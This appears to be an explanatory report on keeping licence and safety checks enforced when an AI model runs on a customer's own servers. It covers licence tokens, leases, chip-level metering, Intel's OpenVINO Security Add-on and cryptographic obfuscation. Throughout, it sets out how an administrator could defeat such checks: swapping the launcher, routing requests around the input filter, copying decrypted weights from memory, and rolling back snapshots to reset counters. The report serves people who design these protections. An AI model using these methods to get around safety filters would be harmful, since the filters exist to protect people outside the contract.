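# Enforcing safety and licence checks when an AI model runs on the customer's own hardware

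## The parties, the checks and what the customer can do

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that computes with them. The companies that build the most capable models have mostly kept both on their own servers, or on those of a cloud partner, and sold access over the internet. Some customers want to run the model on machines in their own buildings. The company that made the model (the provider) wants it to run only under a valid licence and only with its safety filters in place. But the organisation running it (the customer) owns the machine, and its administrators can inspect, change or remove any program that enforces those conditions.

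### Why customers want the model in the building

Many organisations rule out hosted models simply because every request sends the customer's text to somebody else's computer. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT as an example of the danger. Laws and contracts often forbid sending the data out anyway. GitLab (2026), which sells a software-development platform that firms can host themselves, says firms that want AI help with their code face pressures including European rules on data protection and on operational resilience in finance, and German banking supervision. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the Turkish bank Akbank cites local rules that require banks to keep systems and data inside the country, and the oil company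 Petrobras is weighing its requirements for "digital sovereignty", roughly the wish not to depend on an outside operator for something essential.

Some networks have no connection to the outside world, so a hosted model cannot serve them. Viggh and Tsagaratos argue for such air-gapped systems in national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

Cost may be another reason for a customer to run a model on its own hardware, though the saving is far from certain. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a customer with a high volume of requests can avoid metered prices and predict its bill. GitLab warns that a firm running its own models has to buy scarce hardware and hire a team, and that those models will still be months behind the best ones.

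That lag has begun to shrink. On 2 December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced that companies could run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports the same for OpenAI's models. The customer supplies the building, electricity and cooling. AWS installs the machines and, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026), operates them to the standards of its public cloud. Prompts and answers stay in the building, but Business Quarter notes that management still runs through an AWS region outside it. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news summary, adds that automated safety checks run locally while software updates arrive from outside.

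"On premises" can mean that the customer houses a machine that someone else administers. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that the isolation built into AWS's hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. Checks are much harder to enforce when the customer owns the server and holds the administrator password.

### What the provider gives up

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a defence of its contract with the US Department of War, describes the control a provider keeps when its model runs in the cloud. OpenAI says the deployment is cloud-only, with nothing on devices in the field, so it runs the "safety stack" (the filters and monitors around the model) itself. It can update its classifiers, which are smaller models that sort text into permitted and forbidden, and can independently verify whether the Department stays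 within the agreed limits. If the Department broke the terms, OpenAI could terminate the contract. OpenAI was answering critics, and the judgement that these measures suffice is its own, but they clearly depend on where the model runs. On a customer's server, an improved classifier has no effect until the customer installs it, and Microsoft tells buyers of its packaged AI services that they choose when to update. The provider sees no traffic unless the customer sends it. Terminating the contract ends the customer's right to use the model but does not remove the model file from the customer's server.

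Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) states that once the weights have left the builder, the builder has no technical means of enforcing the contract. This is true of unprotected weights, but the article also covers an attempt to change it by keeping the weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves what software it is running.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* says that moving a model from the cloud to the customer's premises changes who has to establish trust. In the cloud, separate companies own and vouch for the hardware, the platform and the weights. On the customer's premises, much of that responsibility passes to the customer, and the provider's property is in a potentially hostile environment, where an attacker may have access to both the device and the model's files. Microsoft distinguishes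 theft of stored files and keys from theft at run time, when a compromised process holds the decrypted weights. Disk encryption protects only the stored copy of the model.

Enforcement is harder on a disconnected machine, because live detection, policy updates and revocation all need a connection. Microsoft says such a machine must carry its own verification and enforcement. Before anyone releases weights or keys to it, a verifier should check that both the running system and the components it will load are trustworthy. Both checks are needed because an approved system can load a poisoned file, and a sound file can run on a compromised system. Permission should then expire unless renewed on fresh evidence.

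Much of Microsoft's advice treats the customer as the defender, who checks the machine to guard against outsiders. A provider that wants to enforce conditions against the customer cannot leave the checking to the customer. The evidence must reach a verifier the provider trusts, and the customer must be unable to forge it. Microsoft counts publishers protecting their models among the parties who rely on such evidence, but it says little about what happens when the publisher's and customer's interests diverge. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is more open about this conflict, stating that model owners cannot trust the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) or the machine's chief administrator not to extract the model.

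### Licence checks and safety checks

A licence check tests whether this customer may run the model now, on this machine, within agreed limits. The simplest kind is an expiry date. Machine binding ties the licence to identifiers of one computer, so that a copied installation will not start elsewhere. A usage cap limits, for example, the number of requests or processors.

Microsoft runs a scheme of this sort for its "disconnected containers", packaged programs that perform tasks such as speech recognition, translation and document reading without the internet. It approves only strategic customers or partners with a real need to work offline. An approved customer connects once to download a licence file. Microsoft says the file will not start the container after its expiry date. The file is also a key that decrypts parts of the program. While the container runs, it writes usage records to a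 folder that the customer provides.

A usage meter on the customer's own disk is weak evidence against that customer, and the payment terms make the vendor less reliant on it. Microsoft invoices connected customers for use beyond their tier, but generally charges disconnected ones for the year in advance. Other vendors ask for regular usage reports. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes a non-AI monitoring product for which staff carry a usage report out of the isolated network every 30 days and bring back a file that renews the licence.

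A safety check controls what the model may be used for. An input filter examines each request before the model receives it, and an output filter examines the answer before the user sees it. A rule that only an approved model version may run is also a safety check, because a customer could otherwise keep an old version with a known weakness or swap in one retrained never to refuse a request. The other common safety check is a mandatory log, which has caused the most friction with customers.

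Anthropic used to let regulated customers have their prompts and answers analysed and then discarded. For its most capable tier, starting with Claude Fable 5, it began keeping them for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse spreads over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a filter that looks at one exchange at a time misses the pattern. For example, each request made with stolen credentials looks ordinary. Banks accepted this argument but still could not use the models, because another company would be storing their sensitive material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse, and the alerts go to the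 customer's own staff.

That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a thief. It does much less when the bank's managers are the problem, because the alert then goes to them. NVIDIA's design for on-premises models has the same conflict over logs. NVIDIA promises the provider exclusive control of the weights, but lets the customer control what operational data the system may log or retain. A provider that wanted a compulsory log would have to negotiate for it.

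If a customer removes a licence check, the provider loses money, which a court can in principle order the customer to repay. Removing a safety check may harm people outside the contract, and how much harm it does depends on the model. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological topics. In a case like that, the safeguards make wider release acceptable to the provider, and losing them matters far more than losing a year's fee.

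### An example deployment

Suppose a bank buys a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic, and a provider installs a language model with 70 billion weights on it. The weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The disk also holds a licence file, a much smaller filter model, and a launcher, the program that performs the checks and then loads the model.

When the bank's staff start the service, the launcher reads the licence file and checks that the licence has not expired by the server's clock and that the machine number in the file matches the server's own. If both checks pass, it loads the filter and spreads the weights over the GPUs, 17.5 GB to each. From then on, every employee's question passes through the filter to the model, the answer passes back through the filter, and a copy of both goes into a log.

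A 140 GB file of weights fits on a portable drive and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in about two minutes at full speed. Anyone who holds the file unencrypted can run the model with other software, without the launcher or the filter.

Three cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme for protecting such a server:

- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the filter model gives a different hash, and nobody can in practice construct another file with the same one.
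- A digital signature is a value that the provider computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the provider and has not changed since, so the bank can read its expiry date but cannot write a later one that passes.
- Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects the 140 GB on the disk, but ordinary GPUs compute on the plain numbers, so a key has to reach the server at some point.

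### Four levels of customer power

Whether any of this holds depends on what the customer is able to do. Four levels cover most cases.

| Level | What this person can do | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Send requests and read answers | Try to word a request so that the filter passes it |
| Administrator with full software control | Read, replace or delete any file; set the clock; cut the network; read ordinary memory | Replace the launcher with one that skips the checks, or copy the weights |
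| Owner with physical access | All of the above, and open the case, move disks, start the machine from other software, attach devices | Take out the disk and read it in another computer |
| Owner with a hardware laboratory and time | All of the above, and probe wires and chips with specialist equipment | Try to recover a key that never leaves the processor in normal use |

The levels describe what someone is able to do, not what they intend to do. Most banks will never try to steal a model, and most of their employees can do only what an ordinary user can, even if the bank as a whole could do more. But an intruder who steals an administrator's password gains the administrator's power without the bank's reasons for restraint. The AWS arrangement does not fit neatly into the levels, because the customer has the machine in its building while AWS controls the software.

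For a purely software protection, the largest step is from user to administrator. An administrator who can replace the program that verifies the licence file's signature does not need to break the signature. The last step matters for hardware protections. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key.

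### What a protection can achieve

A protection may *prevent* an act, which means that a customer at a stated level of power cannot do it. A claim of prevention means little without that level, because file permissions, for example, stop the bank's tellers from copying the weights but do not stop its administrator.

*Delay* is a more modest goal. The customer can defeat the check, but only with time, money or rare skill. That may be enough for a licence check. If the provider replaces the model every six months, a protection that takes eight months to defeat has served its commercial purpose. For a safety check on a dangerous capability, the old model is still dangerous after eight months, so the delay only gives time to prepare.

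*Detection* means that the provider finds out about misuse or unlicensed use. This requires a channel from the machine to the provider. On an air-gapped network, that may be a person who carries a file out once a month, and who can refuse to do so. The provider can still bill for unlicensed use that it detects late, but late detection doesn't prevent harm that misuse has already done.

*Deterrence* works on a customer who could remove the check but decides not to, because the harm from being caught would outweigh the benefit of removing it. A bank answers to a regulator and could lose its reputation and its contract, so deterrence may well do more than anything in the launcher to stop the invented bank from removing the check. It does very little to stop the intruder with the stolen password.

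## Checks that give an answer and checks that release a key

The launcher on the bank's server compares a date and a machine number, then either loads the model or stops. An administrator who wants to run the model without the licence could use another program that skips the comparison and loads the same weights, and the model would give the same answers.

### Why the customer can remove a check

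The claim that a customer can always remove a check of this sort rests on three premises:

1. The machine holds everything needed to produce the model's output.
2. The customer can run any code on the machine.
3. The check only decides whether the computation goes ahead, and contributes nothing to the result.

The comparison that checks the licence contributes nothing to the server's output. Without it, the steps the server carries out when the licence is valid still form a complete program with the same output. The customer's machine already holds the weights and everything else this program needs, so the customer can build and run this version.

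This argument covers what is possible, but not how much work the customer would have to do. For most commercial software, building the unchecked version means finding a few instructions in a large program whose source code the vendor keeps secret. It can be far easier with a language model, because the value lies in the weights and the software for running them is free. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of published models on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. The bank's administrator could do the same with the 140 GB file, but would have to do some programming first if its format were unusual.

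The argument also applies to safety filters. The model computes the same answer whether or not the input filter has checked the question, so the customer can bypass the filter and send the question straight to the model. Bypassing the filter does not remove refusals that the provider has trained into the weights, because they are part of the computation.

Most protections try to make one of the premises false. If the provider encrypts the weights and keeps the key elsewhere, the machine no longer holds everything it needs to run the model. Secure boot, which lets a machine start only software with an approved signature, is meant to stop the customer from running unapproved code. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory even the administrator cannot access, imposes a narrower restriction. The customer can run any code on the rest of the machine, but only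 approved code can reach the decrypted weights. A lock built into the weights makes a secret part of the calculation, so the model works badly without it.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. The premises all still hold after obfuscation, because the unchecked version still exists and the customer only needs more time or skill to find it. The delay may be worth paying for, but a provider should not count it as prevention.

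### A yes or no, and a missing secret

The bank's launcher performs an answer-type check, meaning that it returns yes or no and the rest of the software acts on the answer. However strong the cryptography behind the answer, the result is one bit, and an administrator can change the software to proceed as if that bit were always "yes".

A key-type check supplies something the machine lacks. Suppose the provider encrypts the 140 GB file with a 256-bit key and sends the key only after the bank has shown a valid licence. An administrator who deletes the licence check still has an unreadable file, and trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys is infeasible. Microsoft's disconnected containers work this way, because their licence file also decrypts parts of the program.

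Some checks only appear to release a key. If the launcher tests the licence and then fetches the decryption key from elsewhere in its own code, the key was on the machine all along, and the administrator can extract it or copy the few lines that use it. Such a check still only gives an answer, and it protects the weights only as well as the program hides the key. The two types differ in whether a machine that has never had a valid licence contains enough to decrypt the weights.

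Even a check that releases a key leaves the model exposed while it runs, because ordinary processors compute on unencrypted numbers. The documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running AI models on its processors, describes the usual method, in which the application decrypts the model into a temporary block of memory and loads it from there. Intel's *Secured AI Model Inferencing at the Edge* (2022) warns that other software can then read the model from the host's memory.

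The bank's administrator routinely has to read ordinary memory. Once the key has arrived and the launcher has decrypted the weights, the administrator can save a copy to disk. The machine then again holds everything needed to produce the output, as does any other machine that receives the copy, so one valid release may be enough to run the model indefinitely. A 30-day licence limits when the provider will release the key, but it does not prevent a copy made on the first day from being used after the licence expires.

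Decrypting the model a piece at a time does not help much. A dense language model uses nearly all its weights to produce each word, so the whole model passes through memory within a fraction of a second, and an administrator can save each piece as it appears.

A check that releases a key is still worth having when the model is decrypted into ordinary memory. It protects the model on a stolen disk, in a backup or in transit, and it shuts out anyone who has never had a valid licence. The provider can also encrypt each new version under a new key, so that a customer who copied the old model and stopped paying gets no improvements. But to stop a licensed customer's own administrator from copying the weights, the check has to control where they go once decrypted, which requires protected memory as well as a well-guarded key.

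### What a licence token relies on

A licence token is a small signed file that records what the provider allows. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example for AI chips with only four entries: the chip's identity, a licence number, the number of clock cycles that the chip may run for, and a signature. A token for the bank might look like this:

| Field | At the invented bank | What the field relies on |
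|---|---|---|
| Customer | The bank's name and public key | The bank keeps the matching private key to itself |
| Machine identity | The server's serial number | An identifier that software cannot change |
| Expiry | 31 March | An honest clock |
| Limits | One million requests | A counter that nobody can set back |
| Signature | The provider's signature over all of the above | An unaltered copy of the provider's public key |

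The signature protects the other fields from editing only if the launcher checks it with the right key. The administrator can replace the provider's public key inside the launcher with the bank's own, then sign a new licence with the matching private key. In Petrie's design, the public key is in the chip's firmware (the low-level software built into a device), and the chip rejects firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. The key that verifies the firmware then needs the same protection, so the chain of checks must end in a component that the customer cannot alter.

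The issuer must also guard the private key that signs licences, because anyone who steals it can write valid licences for everybody. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several parties, for instance two thirds of a group of approved regulators.

The customer field mostly helps the provider work out who leaked a licence. The launcher can make the check stricter by requiring the bank to sign a random number with its private key. This stops an outsider who has copied only the token, but a bank that wants to share its licence can hand over the private key too.

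It is hard to identify a machine reliably. Many of the identifiers that a program can read are settings, particularly in a virtual machine, where the administrator chooses the hardware that the software appears to run on. Petrie warns that if the identity is easy to change, an attacker could use a single licence on thousands of chips. But if the identity is very strict, a repair that replaces the main circuit board can invalidate an honest customer's licence.

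The launcher checks the expiry date against the server's clock, which the administrator sets. An air-gapped server has no outside time to compare it with. The launcher could record the latest time it has read and refuse to run when the clock shows an earlier one, but that record would be a file on the bank's own disk, which the administrator can also change.

This exposes it to snapshot rollback. A snapshot is a complete copy of a machine's state, which administrators routinely make for recovery after a failure. An administrator could save one before the first request and restore it when the million requests run out. The launcher would then find a count of zero and an old last-seen time. Signing the record does not help, because the restored record is genuine but out of date. Petrie makes the same point about a chip that keeps its list of used licences in ordinary rewritable memory.

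One remedy is a monotonic counter, a value in hardware that can only go up. Petrie suggests building it from eFuses, microscopic fuses on the chip that cannot be restored once blown. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuses. If each licence uses up one, 100 eFuses would allow a new licence about every 18 days for five years.

The alternative is to make each licence valid only until the chip restarts. Each time the chip starts, it generates random data and includes it in a request, and the issuer signs a licence for that data alone. An old licence fails because it doesn't match the new data. This method needs no stored history, but the chip must get a new licence from the issuer after every restart, which on an air-gapped network may mean someone has to carry a file out by hand.

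### Leases and stop signals

If a provider withdraws permission by sending the server a command to stop, the customer can keep the model running indefinitely by blocking the command or unplugging the network cable. This works because the server runs by default and the customer controls the network.

A lease lapses after a fixed time or amount of use unless the provider renews it, so a customer who blocks the connection prevents the renewal and loses permission when the lease runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues for this arrangement, a "deadman's switch", because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. With a lease, the issuer can switch off a chip by not renewing its permission.

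A lease is stronger only against interference with the channel. It still depends on a trustworthy clock or counter and on a check that the customer has not removed, and it cannot recall weights that somebody has already copied. The customer may also hoard renewals. Petrie's 2024 paper addresses this by having the regulator issue more licences only after receiving an attestation, a report signed by the hardware itself, that the chip has used its earlier ones.

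An honest customer can lose service when renewal fails through no fault of its own. Suppose the bank's lease lasts 30 days and the server renews it every week. Even if the network fails just before a renewal is due, the bank has 23 days to repair it. But a bank that the provider wants to cut off can also keep using the model for up to 30 days. A shorter lease reduces both periods by about the same amount. With a one-day lease, the provider can end the service within 24 hours, but a connection that breaks on Friday evening leaves the staff without a model on Monday morning.

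Petrie proposes licences valid for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency delivery routes. He also warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing keys, all the chips that depend on them would stop permanently, so the issuer needs backups in several places. A bank would also have to worry about billing disputes and its provider going bankrupt. Some customers bring the model in-house so that no outsider can interrupt it, but a lease gives an outsider that power again.

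### Licensing the chip instead of the model

The most detailed designs for leases that work offline come from people concerned with export controls and dangerous AI training, who want to license the chips themselves. In these designs, a government usually issues the licence to the chip's owner. The issuer's problem is similar to the provider's but harder, because it may have to enforce a rule against a hostile state.

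*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a licence for a certain amount of computational work, a meter that measures the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter might track arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy or clock cycles. Because the licence limits work rather than calendar time, the system doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

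Petrie's firmware design measures usage in clock cycles, because every AI chip can already count them and the aim is only to switch the chip on or off. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence that has the chip's identity, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any it has used. If it finds one, it records the number as used and adds the allowance to its meter, which then counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, because keeping it would require rewritable memory that the owner could not tamper with.

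Petrie thought in 2024 that manufacturers could deliver the licence check within a year as a firmware update, and that NVIDIA's H100 chip appeared to have the security features it needs. An owner might try to reinstall older firmware that has a genuine signature but no licence check. To prevent this, the chip stores a version number that can only increase, and rejects any older firmware. The owner can still exploit a flaw in any accepted version until they install the next one, and Petrie does not claim that the design withstands physical attacks on the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes chip licences as a "pause button" for AI development, also accepts that firmware-based licensing would be quick to introduce but open to tampering by well-resourced actors.

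Petrie's later design for off-switches builds the check into the circuitry. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each with its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, accepts only a licence signed for that number, and subtracts one from the allowance for every operation. The issuer's public key is part of the circuit, so there is no stored copy to replace and no secret to extract.

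Each block also performs a small but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The check therefore contributes to the result, and removing a block would also remove the work it does. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. He wants the design to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats stopping a nation state as a more ambitious goal.

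Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says metering on the chip still requires research and has no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips would have it. He adds that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single boundary protecting them. The performance counters in today's chips would be cheaper to use, but engineers built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that checks on the chip face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

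Enforcing these checks is difficult partly because chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues stress. The blog struct (2024) compares the problem to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, which also has to enforce conditions on someone else's machine.

Another shortcoming for a model's provider is that a chip licence controls only whether a chip computes. A bank with a valid licence could still run the model without its filter, or move the weights to a chip that needs no licence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to what a provider wants. They would enclose the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Weights would leave the case only in encrypted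 form, and only approved devices could decrypt them, with the required safeguards in place. The second processor could also block the chip if the owner missed a regular firmware update, due every three months, for example. They are confident that some version of this is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite, was a commercial precedent for licensing parts of a chip. Customers had to buy licences to unlock certain functions of server processors they already owned. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it.

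### Intel's OpenVINO Security Add-on

Intel also built a licence system specifically for AI models, the OpenVINO Security Add-on. The developer uses a tool to encrypt a model and write licences, the software vendor runs a licence service on the internet, and the customer installs a runtime next to the program that serves the model. The developer can limit a licence by time or number of uses.

The OpenVINO guide works through an example with a small face-detection model. The developer encrypts the model's files and creates a master licence, then records a signed reference of the runtime software that the customer is supposed to have. The customer sends a certificate containing its public key. The developer uses these to make a 30-day licence for that customer and that runtime, registers it with the licence service, and sends the customer the encrypted model and the licence. The licence also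 contains the licence server's certificate, so the customer cannot substitute a server that approves everything.

When the customer starts the model server, the runtime contacts the licence service, and the server loads the model only after the service confirms that the licence is valid and within its limits. The service keeps the licence record in its own database, so the customer cannot roll it back by restoring a snapshot. But the system needs an internet connection, so it cannot work on an air-gapped network.

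The basic version encrypts the model but still depends partly on the customer's goodwill. The runtime works inside an ordinary virtual machine, which the OpenVINO guide calls an isolated environment for security-sensitive operations. This isolation protects the runtime from other programs, but the customer administers the host computer and can normally read the virtual machine's memory.

Its key storage has a similar weakness. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys and records which software a machine has started. The virtual machine gets a software imitation of one, which the guide links to the host's real TPM. The imitation keeps its state in a folder on the host, and the guide advises giving only "root", the administrator's account, access to that folder. But the customer controls root on its own host. The basic version therefore suits a customer that wants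 to keep to its licence and needs protection from careless staff or an outside thief, but the guide gives no reason to think it would hold against that customer's administrator.

In 2022, Intel offered a stronger version that puts the runtime and the model server inside SGX, a TEE in some of its processors. Decryption and inference take place in protected memory, and Intel's threat model no longer assumes that the operating system or the machine's operator can be trusted. This addresses the copying of decrypted weights, but only for models that run on the main processor. The bank's model runs on eight GPUs, which SGX does not cover.

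Intel has since abandoned the Add-on. The open-source index ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived, with the last change on 28 October 2024, four years to the day after Intel created it. According to the notice there, Intel has stopped all development, including bug fixes, and anyone who still needs the software should maintain their own copy. Only 16 GitHub users had starred the project, which is a weak measure of interest but doesn't suggest wide adoption. One page of the OpenVINO documentation describes the Add-on as the toolkit's main security measure. It adds that OpenVINO itself doesn't encrypt or authenticate models, and that developers can use third-party tools for this.

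Such tools remain on sale. Thales advertises encryption, copy protection and licensing to prevent theft of AI models, and Irdeto advertises a product that also tracks licences and activations. In these descriptions, neither vendor specifies whether the protection is meant to hold against an administrator of the machine.

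## Obfuscation and what it can hide

A customer who controls the machine can remove any check that only answers yes or no. Obfuscation tries to make this enormously difficult. Cryptographers have precisely defined two versions. Virtual black-box obfuscation would enforce a safety filter even against the machine's administrator, but no tool can achieve it for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation is very probably possible, but it offers a much weaker guarantee and is far too inefficient for a language model. Commercial tools use simpler tricks that at best delay the customer.

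### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Imagine a program on somebody else's server. Anyone can send it an input and read the output, as often as they like, but nobody outside can see the code. Cryptographers call this black-box access. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, study whether a program can give away no more than this to a person who holds the code. They define an obfuscator as a procedure O that turns any program P into a new program O(P), under three conditions:

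1. O(P) computes the same function as P.
2. O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P, so its cost may grow as a fixed power of the original's, but not exponentially.
3. Anything that someone can efficiently compute from O(P), they could also efficiently compute with only black-box access to P.

The third condition is the virtual black-box property. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

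|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ ε

The attacker has the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, such as a guess at whether the program has some property. The simulator knows the program's size but can otherwise only send the program inputs and read its outputs. The gap ε must shrink faster than one over any power of the program's size. If this condition is met, having the code gives the attacker essentially no advantage over being able only to query the program.

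Such an obfuscator would enforce a safety filter. Let m(x) be the model's answer to a question x. The provider writes a program f that returns m(x) if x passes the filter and a refusal otherwise, then obfuscates all of f, including the model's weights. Black-box access to f never reveals m(x) for a question that fails the filter. By the third condition, the bank's administrator could learn no more from the complete file than an ordinary user could by typing in questions.

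Obfuscation of this kind would also prevent the administrator from copying decrypted weights from memory. The administrator can compute everything that appears in memory during a run from the obfuscated program, so by definition the memory contents reveal nothing that the administrator couldn't learn by asking the model questions and reading its answers. There would be no separate weights file to load into other software.

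The filter would still have to catch forbidden questions that a user has reworded, because the obfuscated program gives the same answers as the original. The customer could also collect many permitted answers and train another model on them, since this requires only black-box access.

### Why no general tool can achieve it

The main result of Barak and colleagues' paper, first published in 2001, is that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. The proof relies on the fact that someone who holds a program, rather than just being able to query it, can give it to another program as input.

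Let α and β be two random strings of k bits. The program C outputs β if its input is α, and outputs k zeros for every other input. The program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone with black-box access to C and D learns almost nothing. To get anything but zeros out of C, they have to guess α, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. To get a 1 out of D, they have to submit a program that turns α into β without knowing either string. They therefore cannot distinguish C from a program Z that outputs zeros for every input.

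Someone who holds the obfuscated code of both programs can run D on C, and the output is 1. If they had Z in place of C, the output would be 0, except in the very unlikely case that β is all zeros. Better obfuscation can't prevent this, because the test only requires that the obfuscated programs still work. The code therefore reveals a fact that black-box access does not.

The two programs in that argument are easy to combine into one, with an extra input bit that selects whether it behaves like C or like D. The attacker splits the combined program into its two halves and feeds one half to the other.

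Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, so obfuscation may make C too long to be an input to D. Barak and colleagues solve this by having D output the bits of α in encrypted form and carry out logical operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then work through C one gate at a time without seeing α. At the end, D tests whether the encrypted result is β and, if so, reveals α. For programs built this way, an attacker can reconstruct the entire original source from any program that computes the same function, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time.

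The impossibility result holds even under weaker definitions of obfuscation, in which the obfuscator has unlimited time, only has to hide one bit, or may produce a program that occasionally gives a wrong output. Under widely believed assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, a very simple class of programs that resembles neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Barak and colleagues also construct encryption and signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose secret key an attacker can extract from any program that uses it.

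However, the theorem does not show that every program resists obfuscation. The paper that proves it calls the counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody would build α and β into a language model. Some programs are trivial to obfuscate, because a user can work them out completely from their answers and the code has nothing left to hide. The theorem leaves open whether a particular filtered model could have a virtual black-box obfuscation, but it provides no way to make one. It does rule out a vendor's claim to turn any program into a black box, unless the claim relies on hardware or on a weaker meaning of the term.

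### A weaker guarantee that appears possible

Barak and colleagues proposed weaker definitions that their theorem does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of them was obfuscated.

For example, the formulas (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 give the same value for every x. If a programmer pads both to the same length and obfuscates one with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), nobody can tell from the result which formula it was. But iO is not guaranteed to hide anything that every equivalent program would reveal.

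For years it was unclear whether iO existed at all. Cryptographers proposed many constructions, but each relied on a new mathematical assumption invented for the purpose, and others then showed that several of these assumptions were false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that relies only on assumptions with a long history in other uses. They prove that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard enough:

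- Learning with errors (LWE): solving a system of linear equations in which every equation contains a small error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN): solving a system in which most equations are exact but a few contain large errors.
- SXDH, an assumption about certain mathematical groups: telling a value computed from two secret exponents from a random one.
- Simple pseudorandom generators: telling the output of a very simple generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, from true randomness.

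Earlier work had reduced the problem to one missing component, a special kind of pseudorandom generator, which is a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Part of this generator's seed had to be public, and the formula for its output could multiply at most two private values together. Ordinary generators need more complicated formulas. Jain and colleagues publish the seed with LPN noise added to disguise it. Most of the noise is zero, so a short precomputed correction can repair the errors it causes while keeping the formula within the two-value limit.

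These assumptions could still be false, but cryptographers have studied all of them for reasons unrelated to iO. The result is strong evidence that iO is possible.

It is much less clear that iO would protect a safety filter. It would if there is a program f′ that has the same size as the filtered model f and responds to every input exactly as f does, but contains nothing from which anyone could work out the forbidden answers. An attack that extracted forbidden answers from the obfuscated f would fail on the obfuscated f′, so the attacker could use it to tell the two apart, which iO by definition prevents. The provider does not need to know what f′ looks like.

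If no such program f′ exists, iO does not guarantee that the forbidden answers stay hidden. Nobody knows how to tell whether one exists for a given language model. The knowledge behind a model's forbidden chemistry answers probably overlaps heavily with the knowledge behind its permitted ones, and f′ would have to reproduce every permitted answer exactly, including the mistakes. A provider that knew how to build f′ would not need obfuscation, because it could give f′ to the bank openly.

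### What iO costs

According to *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised June 2026), indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "remains far from practical". iO is usually built from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn only a chosen function of the hidden data. This used to require running the encryption again for every input bit, each run inside another. *Diamond iO* replaces these nested runs with matrix multiplications, which Suegami and colleagues estimate makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

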